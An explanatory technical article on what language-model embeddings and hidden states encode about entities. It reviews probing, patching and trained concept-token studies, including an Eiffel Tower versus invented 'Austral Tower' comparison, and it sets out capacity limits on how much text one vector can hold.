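# What learned concept embeddings encode about entities, and how to interpret them

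## Embeddings, hidden states and the ways to inspect them

In a large language model, an embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that stands for a word, a name or a fragment of a word. The model computes with these vectors, so anything it outputs about a particular thing depends on them. If a model has a vector for "Eiffel Tower", that vector may encode facts about the tower, such as its height and the city it stands in. It may instead only identify the tower, with a pattern distinctive enough that later parts of the model respond to it with facts from their own parameters. The model answers "Paris" in both cases, so the answer alone does not show where the fact was stored. The difference matters most where facts are scarce or absent, as with a village that the training text mentions twice or a detective who exists only in novels.

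### How a name becomes a vector

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary. *Aligned at the Start* (Khatir, Kabra and Reddy, 2024) gives the vocabulary size as 32,000 for Google's T5 and 128,256 for Meta's Llama 3. The model's embedding table has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the model looks up the row for each token in the text. This row is the token's input embedding, and it is the same whatever sentence the token appears in.

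The rows then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions into the vector at a token's position, and a feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The resulting vector is a hidden state. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) worked mainly with Llama 2-7B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A three-token name produces 96 hidden states in that model.

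Most names span several tokens. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) gives the example "Eif|fel|_tower", and 87% of the names in the benchmark it used took two or more tokens. The embedding table has a row for "tower", which is also used for water towers and the Tower of London. It has no row for the Eiffel Tower, which therefore has no input embedding of its own. The closest thing to a vector for it is a hidden state, which the model assembles as it processes the name.

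These models attach facts about an entity mainly at the last token of its name, because they process text from left to right. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of the Space Needle in Seattle. The model cannot attach facts about Seattle until it reaches "Needle", because "Space" could be the start of something else.

Models combine the pieces of a split word in their early layers. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) measured how much the second half of a split word attends to the first half, and found that this attention peaks in the second and third layers and then falls by up to about 90%. This is consistent with information moving quickly to the last position, where the feed-forward networks then process it. Busigin and Pinter likewise found that attention delivers a weak signal from the earlier fragment and that the feed-forward network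 combines it with the last fragment's own vector. In Llama 2-7B, this process starts in the second layer. However, both studies concern ordinary words, and Busigin and Pinter used only words that the tokenizer can also represent as a single token, because they needed the whole word for comparison. "Eiffel Tower" has no single-token version, so applying the result to names requires a further inference.

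In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) extracted the hidden state at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, and had the model describe each one. It described a country from the first three layers, a royal title from the fourth and fifth, and Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage, from the sixth. The descriptions were much poorer for the 200 least popular entities in their data than for the 200 most popular.

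Even a well-assembled hidden state does not contain everything about the name. Morand and colleagues trained a short prompt to make a model write out a name using only the hidden state of the name's last token. Their best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and one of these models reached 93% when it could also copy from the original sentence. Without the sentence, the figure for random three-token sequences was 9%, so the ability is specific to names or something like them. A name's frequency in the training text affected accuracy more than its number of tokens. Morand and colleagues conclude that models do not, in general, store the whole name at its last token, and can use attention to retrieve the rest from the text.

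### Four kinds of vector

Researchers use "embedding" for several different things, and results about one do not automatically hold for another.

| Vector | One for each | Varies with context | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | token in a model's vocabulary | no | the row for "France" in a model's table |
| Static word vector | word in a corpus | no | word2vec, GloVe, fastText |
| Entity vector | identified entity, such as a Wikipedia article | no | Wikipedia2Vec |
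| Hidden state | token position in a text, at each layer | yes | "tower" in "the Eiffel tower", after layer 6 |

Input embeddings and static word vectors are easy to confuse because both assign fixed numbers to a piece of text. Khatir and colleagues distinguish them by origin and use. A static word vector is the final output of an older, separate method, which computes it from the words that occur together in a corpus. An input embedding is a parameter of the language model, trained with the rest of the model and used as input to its first layer.

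An entity vector represents a particular thing rather than its name, so two people called Michael Jordan get separate vectors, while a static word embedding has a single vector for "Jordan" that covers both of them and the country. *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information* (Runge and Hovy, 2020) compares eight ways of building entity vectors. One of them, Wikipedia2Vec, learns by jointly predicting which words surround a given word, which words surround mentions of a given entity, and which Wikipedia articles link to that entity. Another, BigGraph, learns from a database of relations between entities and uses no running text.

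A researcher using hidden states has to choose a token position and a layer. The usual position is the last token of the mention, but a left-to-right model has not yet processed the rest of the sentence at that point. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) works around this by giving the model the sentence twice and taking the hidden state from the second copy.

The content of all four kinds depends, directly or indirectly, on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the contexts in which a word occurs define its meaning. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the linguist J. R. Firth. Each time a word appears in training, the procedure adjusts its numbers to predict the surrounding text a little better, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. A name that the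 corpus rarely mentions receives few adjustments. The procedure doesn't check whether an entity exists, so a fictional name can receive many. London, Watson and Baker Street surround Sherlock Holmes's name much as real places and colleagues surround a real detective's.

### Training a vector for a new token

If the Eiffel Tower has no row of its own in the embedding table, a researcher can give it one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes the basic method. The researcher adds a new token to the vocabulary and a new row to the table, places the token in otherwise ordinary sentences, and trains only that row. The model is called frozen because its existing parameters stay fixed. With Llama 2-7B, training would change 4,096 numbers out of about seven billion.

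In the variant of Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, the sentences come from texts that define a concept, with the new token in place of every mention of it. Suppose one of them reads "[new token] stands in Paris". The frozen model processes the sentence and assigns a probability to each next word. If "Paris" gets a low probability, the error is large. The training procedure works out how that error would change if each number in the new row were slightly higher or lower, moves all of them a small step in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this over all the sentences. This is gradient descent, and the quantity it reduces is

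L(e) = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; e),

where e is the new row, xₜ is the token at place t, and the sum runs over the training text.

Each sentence constrains the row. When two sentences both begin with the token and then continue differently, no values in the row can make the model predict both continuations with certainty, so the trained row is a compromise. Sastre and Rosá hypothesize that the best compromise is the vector that best captures the concept. This is plausible but does not follow from the mathematics, because encoding anything that makes the text easier to predict, including its genre and tone, lowers the loss. Sastre and Rosá trained tokens for the Eiffel Tower and for an invented "Austral Tower" partly to see what such a row encodes.

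The details of training vary. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues start the new row as a copy of a neutral word, such as "accurate" or "single", and use a loss that compares preferred answers with rejected ones. They noticed that training can make the new vector unusually long, and tried a penalty to keep its length near 1. In every variant, a prompt without the new token gives exactly the same output as in the original model, so the training text can have changed only the new row. But the row acts through the whole frozen model, so a correct answer about the tower may draw on what the model had already learned.

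The technique has two well-known forerunners. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained a few artificial token vectors that are placed before every input for a given task. For an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, five such vectors contain 20,480 numbers. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to image generators and called it textual inversion. They used three to five pictures of, say, a particular cat to train the vector of one new word, which users could then put after "an oil painting of" to request a painting of that cat. Prompt tuning is meant to improve performance on a task, whereas textual inversion, like the recipe above, produces a vector that works as a word in a sentence.

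### Ways to inspect a vector

Researchers have four main ways to find out what a vector of thousands of unlabelled numbers encodes, and they use each one to answer a different question.

*Similarity* tells what a vector is near. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The cosine of two vectors is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0), the sum is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so replacing (3, 4, 0) with (30, 40, 0) still gives 0.96.

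Khatir and colleagues used this measure to link the rows of several embedding tables to their nearest neighbours, then searched for densely connected groups. Personal names, places and numbers formed separate groups before any layer had processed them. In the Albert model, the groups of names and places matched outside lists with an average precision of 0.81 for one setting of the method. Years from 1816 to 2021 were also arranged in order, and 96% of them were among the three nearest neighbours of both the year before and the year after. So a single row can contain more information than an arbitrary label, at least for tokens common enough to have their own row. But a high cosine doesn't show in what respect two vectors are alike, and it can mislead in other ways too.

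*Probing* tells what can be predicted from a vector. A probe is a simple model that researchers train separately, on vectors whose correct answers they already know. A linear probe for latitude computes w · v + b, where v is a city's vector; the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on some cities and test them on others. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (squared error / total variance),

with both quantities summed over the test cities. Say that three cities lie at latitudes 40, 50 and 60 and the probe predicts 42, 49 and 58. The squared errors add up to 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. The squared distances from the mean latitude add up to 100 + 0 + 100 = 200, so R² = 1 − 9/200 = 0.955. A probe that always guesses the mean scores 0, and on unfamiliar cities a bad probe can score below that.

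Where the answer is a category, researchers count correct classifications instead. Runge and Hovy tested their eight kinds of entity vector on 22 such tasks, from identifying a person's century of birth to deciding which of two places has more inhabitants. They used simple probes and small training sets, with 500 examples per label, to see how easily the information could be extracted. Most of the vectors encoded an entity's type (person, city, company) extremely well, so a probe meant to tell true pairs of related entities from false ones could reject a false pair merely because one member was the wrong type. To prevent this, Runge and Hovy built their false pairs from entities of matching type. Such controls make a probe's score more trustworthy, but because the probe is separate from the model, it can decode a property from a vector even if the model never uses that property.

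*Asking the model* produces a description in words. For a trained token, the prompt can simply request synonyms. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues warn that the reply may be unrelated to what the token does, so they test it by putting the description in the token's place and comparing the model's behaviour. A hidden state can't be typed into a prompt, so it needs more preparation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues run the model on a text that mentions the entity and save the hidden state at the name's last token. Then they run the model on a second prompt, such as "The largest city in x", replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue the text.

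In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' comparison on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, this method clearly outperformed a linear probe on six of twelve kinds of knowledge. It named a country's currency in 51.0% of cases, against 17.7% for the probe, and a company's chief executive in 47.8%, against 5.0%. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing a probe, while the method passed if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens for at least one choice of layer. More importantly, the layers after the replacement can add information, so a correct answer does not prove that the vector itself stored all of it, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the hidden state might only identify Japan, and later layers might supply "yen".

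*Intervening* shows what a vector causes. The researcher changes the vector, or something that feeds into it, and observes the output. Busigin and Pinter split "poor" into "po|or" and "error" into "err|or". Llama 2-7B reconstructs the first word well from its fragments and the second badly. They took the output of the second layer's attention step at "or" in the "po|or" run and inserted it at the same point in the "err|or" run. The hidden state near the end of the model then resembled that of "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the exchange closed 53% of the gap between a failed and a successful reconstruction. They used similarity to measure the effect, but the exchange shows that the attention output caused the change.

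Interventions can also be much cruder. In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge or answered as if it were the bridge. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) explains that the developers did this by altering the model's internal activations as it ran, without changing the prompt. The demonstration shows that some pattern in the activations makes the model talk about the bridge, but it cannot show whether the same pattern also encodes the bridge's length or the year it opened.

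Changing a model's parameters is a more direct way to study the facts it stores. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduces ROME, a method that edits one association at a time, in one direction only. Changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two separate edits. At least some of what a model can say about a landmark therefore depends on parameters outside the landmark's own vector, and a vector that helps the model get from the Space Needle to Seattle may not help it get from Seattle to the Space Needle.

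## The Eiffel Tower and an invented tower, each learned as one token

One way to tell whether a fact is stored in a learned token or retrieved from the model is to train two tokens in the same way, one for an entity the model already has facts about and one for an entity it can't have facts about. Sastre and Rosá did this with the Eiffel Tower and the "Austral Tower" of Montevideo, which doesn't exist. The frozen model had no facts about the Austral Tower, so any correct detail it gave had to come from the new vector, the prompt or a lucky guess. The study appeared as a preprint in January 2026, and in July 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics published a version three pages longer with the same abstract.

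### Training the two tokens

Sastre and Rosá used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. For the Eiffel Tower, they took the full Wikipedia article and replaced every "Eiffel Tower" with the new token. For the invented Austral Tower, they had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet write a 35-page Wikipedia-style article in Spanish, consistent with itself and with Uruguayan history. It describes a steel-and-glass structure on the port promenade, inaugurated on 25 August 1925, and compares its symbolic importance to that of the Eiffel Tower. In this article they kept the name beside the token, as "[token] (Austral Tower)", so that the model could learn what the tower was called.

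They then cut each article into passages that contained the token exactly once, at a position that varied between passages. Training went through the article three times, and gradient descent updated the vector once after each passage. The same vector therefore had to help predict every passage, whether it was about the tower's construction, height or visitors.

Because Llama processes text from left to right, only the words after the token in each passage train its vector. In the paper's English translation, one sentence in the Austral article begins "Since its inauguration on August 25, 1925, the Austral Tower has stood out". The date comes before the name, so this mention of the tower can't train the vector on the date. The previous mention can, but only if the cut between the two passages falls after the date.

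Repetition also affects what the vector encodes. If "Montevideo" follows the token in dozens of passages, they all push the vector in a similar direction. An architect's name that follows the token in a single passage affects only three training steps in total, and the steps for every other passage come in between. The vector should therefore encode the general theme of an article more easily than a detail mentioned once.

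Unlike the Eiffel token, the Austral token was always followed immediately by the tower's name in brackets, so a vector could lower the loss considerably just by predicting that name. The model could then also use the name to predict later words, which left less for the vector to contribute.

### What the model answered

Sastre and Rosá tested each token with ten prompts that they wrote by hand. Six were chat messages and four were unfinished sentences for the model to continue. Some prompts had a separate version for each tower. The study describes most of the answers in a phrase rather than printing them:

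| Prompt | With the Eiffel token | With the Austral token |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it? | correct | an invented builder with a plausible Uruguayan name |
| Where is it? | correct | correct, with added details that are not in the article |
| Tell me everything you know about it | coherent summary of the key facts | a large tower in Montevideo, with invented height, date and architect |
| Summarize it in one line | correct | correct in general, wrong height |
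| Make a joke about it | a joke about the tower's "angle" | almost the same joke |
| What could compete with it? | well-known landmarks | a newly invented tower |
| It is particularly attractive because … | factual reasons | reasons consistent with the article |
| Of it and another landmark, I would rather visit the one located in … | Paris | New York |
| Paris (or Montevideo) is to it as New York is to … | the Statue of Liberty | the Statue of Liberty |
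| Iron (or crystal) is to it as stone is to … | a cathedral | a cathedral |

The answers about the Eiffel Tower contained no reported errors. With the Austral token, the model consistently described a large and culturally important tower associated with Montevideo, but it got the builder, height and construction date wrong. Sastre and Rosá say their second factual question is about when the tower was built, but the prompt in their table is about its location, so the evidence about dates comes only from the long summary. That summary is also the model's own description of what the token means, like those that *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* elicits for other trained tokens.

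The answers about location are the most informative, because two prompts tested the same fact and gave different results. When asked directly, the model placed the Austral Tower in Montevideo. In the sentence about which landmark to visit, it wrote "New York" and gave "Buenos Aires" a higher probability than "Montevideo". Buenos Aires is the capital of neighbouring Argentina and lies on the same estuary as Montevideo. Sastre and Rosá conclude that the vector does not fully determine the city.

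However, this sentence is a strange test of location. For the Eiffel token, the other landmark was the Statue of Liberty, so "Paris" and "New York" would both have been sensible endings. Judging by the order of the variants in the table, the version for the Austral token seems to have paired it with the Eiffel Tower. In that case neither landmark is in New York, and the model failed at the sentence itself, apart from what it had learned about Montevideo. The ranking of the two South American cities is still evidence of a weak association, but it comes from a single awkward sentence.

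### Does the token select knowledge or store it?

Sastre and Rosá infer from this contrast that a trained token mainly selects knowledge and is unreliable for storing it. The model already represents the Eiffel Tower, so training only has to find a vector that activates this representation, and the frozen parameters supply the facts. The model has no such representation of the Austral Tower. They argue that its vector instead acts as an "attractor", which draws the model's output towards a coherent theme without fixing the details, so the model invents plausible ones.

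Gal and colleagues also presented training as finding something already present, describing textual inversion as finding new words in the model's existing embedding space.

The best argument for the selection reading is that only the Eiffel token led to the right builder, even though both tokens went through the same kind of training. If three passes through an article were enough to write a builder's name into a vector, the Austral token would probably have worked too. The simplest explanation is that the model had already learned who built the Eiffel Tower from its earlier training data, which didn't include the invented tower's builder.

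But this comparison is imperfect, because the two articles differ in length, origin and perhaps language, and only one of them had the tower's name next to the token. The Eiffel Tower is also named after its builder. Sastre and Rosá replaced the phrase "Eiffel Tower", which would leave "Gustave Eiffel" in the training text. A vector that made the word "Eiffel" likely would make it much easier both to identify the tower and to answer who built it. Asking for the height or the opening year would be a harder test.

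The experiment shows that this training procedure failed to store several facts, but it doesn't show that a single vector has no room for them. *Memory Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2025) got Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce every text tested, up to about 240 tokens long, from one trained vector per text. A builder, a height and a date take up far less space. However, *Memory Tokens* trained each vector on one fixed text, repeated until the model could output it exactly or training reached a limit on repetitions, while the Austral token was trained on 35 pages in three passes. Reciting a text is also a different task from answering questions about it.

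The length of training could also matter. For a token that stood for a teaching technique, described below, Sastre and Rosá made 200 passes through eight short definitions. That is 1,600 steps if each definition took one step, but the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the vector, was 100 times smaller than for the towers. The preprint reports only one training schedule for the towers and does not show whether more passes or a one-page article would have preserved the builder's name.

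Even the invented details are weak evidence about the vector, because language models also make up facts about unfamiliar names without a trained token. When the model gives the Austral Tower a false architect, the vector has neither supplied the right name nor kept the model from making one up, but it does not necessarily encode the false name.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

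Some of the ten prompts might produce the reported answers whatever the token means. The New York analogy prompt contains the name of a city, an unknown item that belongs to it, and then "New York", so the Statue of Liberty is an obvious continuation even for a model that ignores the token. A cathedral is likewise a natural thing to associate with stone. Both tokens led to these same two answers, as we would expect if both meant "famous structure" or if neither had any effect.

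Running the same prompts with an untrained token, such as a random vector or a copy of an unrelated word's embedding, would help to decide this. If the model still answered with the Statue of Liberty and a cathedral, we could learn nothing about the trained vectors from those two prompts. If it produced nonsense, we could at least conclude that training had added some information to both vectors. The preprint reports no such comparison for the towers.

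*Self-Interpretable Concept Representations* uses a related method. It trains a small adapter, a set of extra parameters that helps a frozen model describe its internal vectors in words. The model's first guess at a topic was right in 94% of cases with the trained adapter, compared with 1% for untrained baselines. The low baseline score is useful because it rules out the prompt or a general tendency of the model as the source of most of the right answers.

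It seems unlikely that an unknown word would lead to a joke about an angle, so both vectors probably encoded something about towers. But the model may tell this joke about any tower. The Austral article also mentions the Eiffel Tower, so training could have moved the Austral vector towards it. Training one token on an article about a bridge and another on an article about a third tower would help interpret the joke. If the joke appears for the third tower but not for the bridge, it shows that a vector encodes "tower" but is little evidence of which tower.

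The Austral Tower also needs a control that uses its written name. "Austral" means "southern" in Spanish, so a model given only the name could already guess that it is a landmark in the southern hemisphere. It is less likely to guess Montevideo, so the direct answer about location is the study's best evidence that the vector absorbed something from the article beyond the name. Running all ten prompts with the written name in place of the token would measure how much it absorbed. Training a second Austral token without the name in brackets would show whether the theme still appears when it can come only from the article.

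The written name is also useful for the Eiffel Tower, where it can help test whether the token selects knowledge the model already has. *CoLLEGe* (2024) introduces a method that generates a vector for a new word from a few example sentences. During training, the new tokens replace words the language model already knows, so its predictions with the new token can be compared with its predictions with the real word. For the Eiffel token, one could compare the model's next-word probabilities after the token with those after "Eiffel Tower". If the token selects existing knowledge, the two sets of probabilities should be close, and the model should repeat any mistakes it makes about the tower under its ordinary name.

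None of these comparisons shows where the correct facts about the Eiffel Tower come from, because the Wikipedia article and the frozen model contain many of the same facts. Two changes to the training text could distinguish these sources. One is to delete every mention of a fact, such as the tower's height, before training the token, and then ask the model for it. A correct answer would have to come from the frozen parameters. The other is to replace the height throughout the article with a false one. If the model then gives the real height, the token selects a fact already stored in the frozen model, whereas if it gives the false height, the vector has stored a new fact that overrides the old one.

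Sastre and Rosá's Austral Tower experiment lacks an obvious baseline, in which the model answers the same questions with the full 35-page article in its prompt. If the model can name the builder from the article but not from the token, compressing the article into a vector lost the information. If it can't name him from either, the problem may be the model or the question.

Finally, the study gives no score. Ten prompts with one-phrase descriptions cannot show how often an answer would recur with different wording, or with a second token trained on the same article. A more sensitive measure would compare the probabilities of a right answer and a similar wrong one:

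s = log p(Montevideo) − log p(Buenos Aires).

Suppose the trained token gives Montevideo a probability of 0.02 and Buenos Aires 0.05. Then s = log(0.4) ≈ −0.92, using natural logarithms, and the model ranks the wrong city higher. If an untrained token gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01, then s = log(0.1) ≈ −2.30, so training has moved the model towards Montevideo by about 1.39, although Buenos Aires is still ahead. These numbers are made up, but they show why we can't tell from the reported ranking how much the vector learned. We would also need the untrained token's score for comparison, and we could average the differences over many facts and wordings.

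### Tokens for hallucination and for a teaching technique

The study's other two experiments concern behaviours, and for these Sastre and Rosá did include several baselines. In the first, they trained a token on definitions of "hallucination", the production of fluent statements with no basis in fact. They then asked Llama questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, without giving it access to the articles. A second language model classified each reply as correct, hallucinated or no answer.

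The model hallucinated on 28.7% of the questions with no special instruction, 21.9% when told not to generate the token's concept, and 31.2% when told to generate it. The token therefore affected behaviour in the expected direction, but negating it did not improve precision, the share of attempted answers that are correct. Since hallucinations fell by about a quarter and precision did not rise, correct answers must also have fallen by about a quarter. Negating the token made the model answer less often without making it better at recognizing which of its answers were wrong. Sastre and Rosá suggest that the model is poorly calibrated, meaning that it cannot predict well whether an answer will be right.

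Putting the full definitions in the prompt gave almost the same overall rates as negating the token, but the two methods often led to different outcomes on the same question. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The vector therefore does not simply reproduce the effect of the text it was trained on.

The other behaviour was recasting, a technique in which a language teacher corrects a learner by repeating the sentence in its right form. If a child says "she like reading", the teacher might reply "She likes reading" and ask which books. GPT-5 wrote eight definitions of the technique, with 64 mentions of the word for the token to replace. For the test, Sastre and Rosá used 306 short answers based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren who were learning English, 215 of which contained an error. They classified the model's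 replies by hand:

| Instruction to the model | Recasts an error | Corrects an error explicitly | Corrects an answer that has no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to correct | 23.3% | 23.7% | 7.7% |
| Use the token's technique | 62.3% | 26.0% | 53.8% |
| Avoid the token's technique | 20.5% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Use "recasting" | 16.7% | 78.1% | 70.3% |
| Use "recasting", with all definitions in the prompt | 94.0% | 5.6% | 90.1% |

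The comparison between the token and the ordinary word is fair because the prompts were otherwise identical. With the word "recasting", the model mostly pointed out errors explicitly, and it recast fewer of them than with no instruction. With the token, it recast 62.3%. Here the vector did more than select the model's associations with the word, since those led to the wrong behaviour. It may have combined abilities the model already had, such as rephrasing a sentence and keeping its meaning, in a way that the word did not.

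The definitions in the prompt had a much stronger effect, but they also led the model to correct nine out of ten answers that needed no correction. With the token, it corrected more than half of such answers. The model followed the instruction to ask another question only 63.1% of the time with the definitions, compared to 98.0% with the token.

The result for the negated token is harder to interpret. Compared with no instruction, it reduced recasting by only about three percentage points but explicit correction by almost sixteen. If the vector encoded recasting specifically, we would expect recasting to fall more. Another explanation is that the model may have interpreted the instruction not to use the token's technique "to correct mistakes" as an instruction to leave mistakes alone. An untrained token in the same sentence might have suppressed correction just as much.

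## How much text a single vector can hold

The Austral Tower's vector led Llama to the right city but to the wrong builder, height and date. One possible explanation is that a single vector is too small to hold these facts. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give a simple upper bound on the number of tokens L that a model could reproduce from one input vector:

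L ≤ d × b / log₂|V|,

where d is the number of entries in the vector, b is the number of bits in each entry, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 entries of 16 bits make 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits if all tokens are equally likely, so the bound is about 3,860 tokens.

At 300 words a page, a 35-page article has more than 10,000 tokens, well over this bound. But the three facts the model got wrong need only about 109 bits, less than 0.2% of the vector. A five-token name for the builder takes at most 85 bits, a date within a known century (one of about 36,525 days) takes about 15, and a height of up to 512 whole metres takes 9. Size alone therefore does not explain why the facts were missing.

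However, the bound only describes the number format. A frozen model might be able to use just a small part of those 65,536 bits.

### Training a vector to reproduce a text

To measure the usable part, Kuratov and colleagues placed one trainable vector before a text and adjusted it until a frozen model predicted the text as well as possible. They trained a separate vector for each text, for up to 5,000 steps. The texts came from old books, which the models had probably seen in training, from fan fiction published after October 2024, which they had not, and from words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. This table shows the longest texts, in tokens, for which the models passed a threshold of 99% correct predictions:

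| Model | Books | Fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The results for books and fan fiction are almost the same, so having seen a text before gave the models no visible advantage.

The similar experiment in *Memory Tokens* used three sets of 20 shorter texts and no random words. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced every text, but smaller models did worse. Llama 3.2 3B reproduced 17 of the 20 snippets from a blog post, which averaged 23 tokens, but only 7 of the 20 longer excerpts, which averaged 213. GPT-2, which is much smaller, reproduced 11 of the snippets and none of the longer excerpts.

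Llama 3.1 8B needed 147 steps on average to learn a snippet and 708 to learn a longer excerpt, while an Austral Tower fact that appeared in only one passage got three steps. The learning rates were different, so the counts are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make the training schedule a serious possible explanation for the Austral results.

Kuratov and colleagues measured the 1,568-token figure using teacher forcing, which means the model predicted each token with the correct preceding text in place. When a model writes on its own, an early mistake can make everything after it wrong. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained vectors for texts of this length that scored 99.1% with teacher forcing, with the few errors concentrated in the first two tokens. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote unaided, it matched only 0.4% of the text.

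Tarasov and colleagues' own method adds one token to the text each time the model correctly predicts all the tokens so far. With it, Llama 3.1 8B reached an average of 1,438 tokens. The main text of the paper presents this as a guarantee of perfect unaided reproduction, but an appendix reports only about 68–70% accuracy. Training stopped as soon as the right token scored even slightly higher than every other token, so tiny numerical differences during generation could change which token ranked first. When they required a clear margin, the model reproduced texts perfectly, at average lengths of up to 843 tokens. That is still more than enough to state a builder, a date and a height.

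### Predictable text takes less space

Llama 3.1 8B could handle about twice as many tokens of natural text as of random words. Kuratov and colleagues explain this by how hard each text is to predict. A token to which the model gives probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 costs 10. Adding these up over a text gives its total surprisal H. The contribution of the vector is the reduction

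C = H(without the vector) − H(with the vector).

For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduction averaged 4,866 bits for books and 4,541 for random words, although the longest random texts had only half as many tokens. The model could reproduce a text if its total surprisal was below the model's limit. For texts above the limit, the vector removed a roughly constant number of bits regardless of length. The vector therefore has to supply only what the model cannot predict. The pattern was less exact in the Pythia models. For Pythia-1.4B, the reduction was 793 bits for books and 1,108 for random words.

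In practice, Llama 3.1 8B used about 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits, which is still more than 40 times the 109 bits needed for the three missing facts. Tarasov and colleagues, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, measured a surprisal of about 3.6 bits per token in long book passages. At that rate, the whole Austral article, at 10,000 tokens, would take 36,000 bits. That would fit in the vector's number format, but it is more than seven times what Llama 3.1 8B could use.

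Some parts of an article also take more training steps to store than others. Tarasov and colleagues, whose method added tokens one by one, found that tokens with higher surprisal tended to need more steps. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models, and it was positive for all 50 texts tested with each model. A model can hardly predict an invented architect's name, but it can easily predict a general description of a large city landmark. This fits the result for the Austral vector, which captured the theme of the article and lost the details, although the correlation is moderate and comes from a different kind of training.

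The amount of text also depends on the model that reads the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B down to its first few layers and briefly trained each shortened version to compensate for the missing ones. The model could reproduce 119 tokens from a vector with one layer, 304 with four, and 774 with all 36. The vector thus encodes the text in a form that the rest of the model is needed to decode.

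Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, derive a limit by counting. Suppose the model can tell apart numbers that differ by at least ε, and all numbers in its vectors lie between −r and r. Each number then has at most about 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values, and m vectors of d numbers can form at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different prompts. If the model always chooses the most probable next token, each prompt leads to one output, so this is also the largest possible number of outputs. But there are |V|ⁿ possible texts of n tokens. Once n exceeds

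m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln|V|,

there are more texts than prompts, and the share that the model can produce falls exponentially with every further token. With 2¹⁶ distinguishable values per number, the formula gives the same 3,860 tokens for one Llama vector as the calculation above.

Meyer and colleagues tested this with one to five trained vectors and required the models to write the texts unaided. As predicted, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply, and this length grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. But the simplest version of the formula overestimated the number of tokens per vector by a factor of 8 to 20, depending on the model. Meyer and colleagues reduced this to a factor of 6 to 15 by better estimating which vectors the models use, and then to 5 to 11 by also accounting for some tokens being the most probable choice for more vectors than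 others. The formula can rule out a text that is too long, but it can't show that training will find the right vector for a shorter one.

### One fixed text or many passages

Training a vector to replay a text is easier than training one on many passages about an entity. In the replay experiments, the vector always comes first and the same words always follow, so each prediction has exactly one right answer. If the first word is "The", training can raise its probability close to 1, then do the same for the second word given "The", and so on. The loss can therefore fall almost to zero.

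Suppose a new token begins four passages, which continue with "opened", "stands", "attracts" and "has". At best, a vector gives each word a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits per passage, or 8 bits in total. Even a vector with a million entries could not reduce this loss. For the Austral token, this conflict between continuations arose only after the bracketed name.

The words before the token can resolve some of the conflict. After "The architect of", for example, a vector could make one person's name likely, and after "The height of" it could make a number likely. But this requires the vector to encode a different answer for each context. A short training run favours what the passages have in common, so the vector may never encode a fact from a single passage, even if it has room for it.

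### Why a stored text may not answer questions

A vector that can make a model write out an article may not let the model answer questions about it. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá report that, without further training of the model, they could use the stored information only to reproduce the text. They give no scores for their attempts at other uses, but they suspect that the model would need fine-tuning on examples of questions answered with such vectors.

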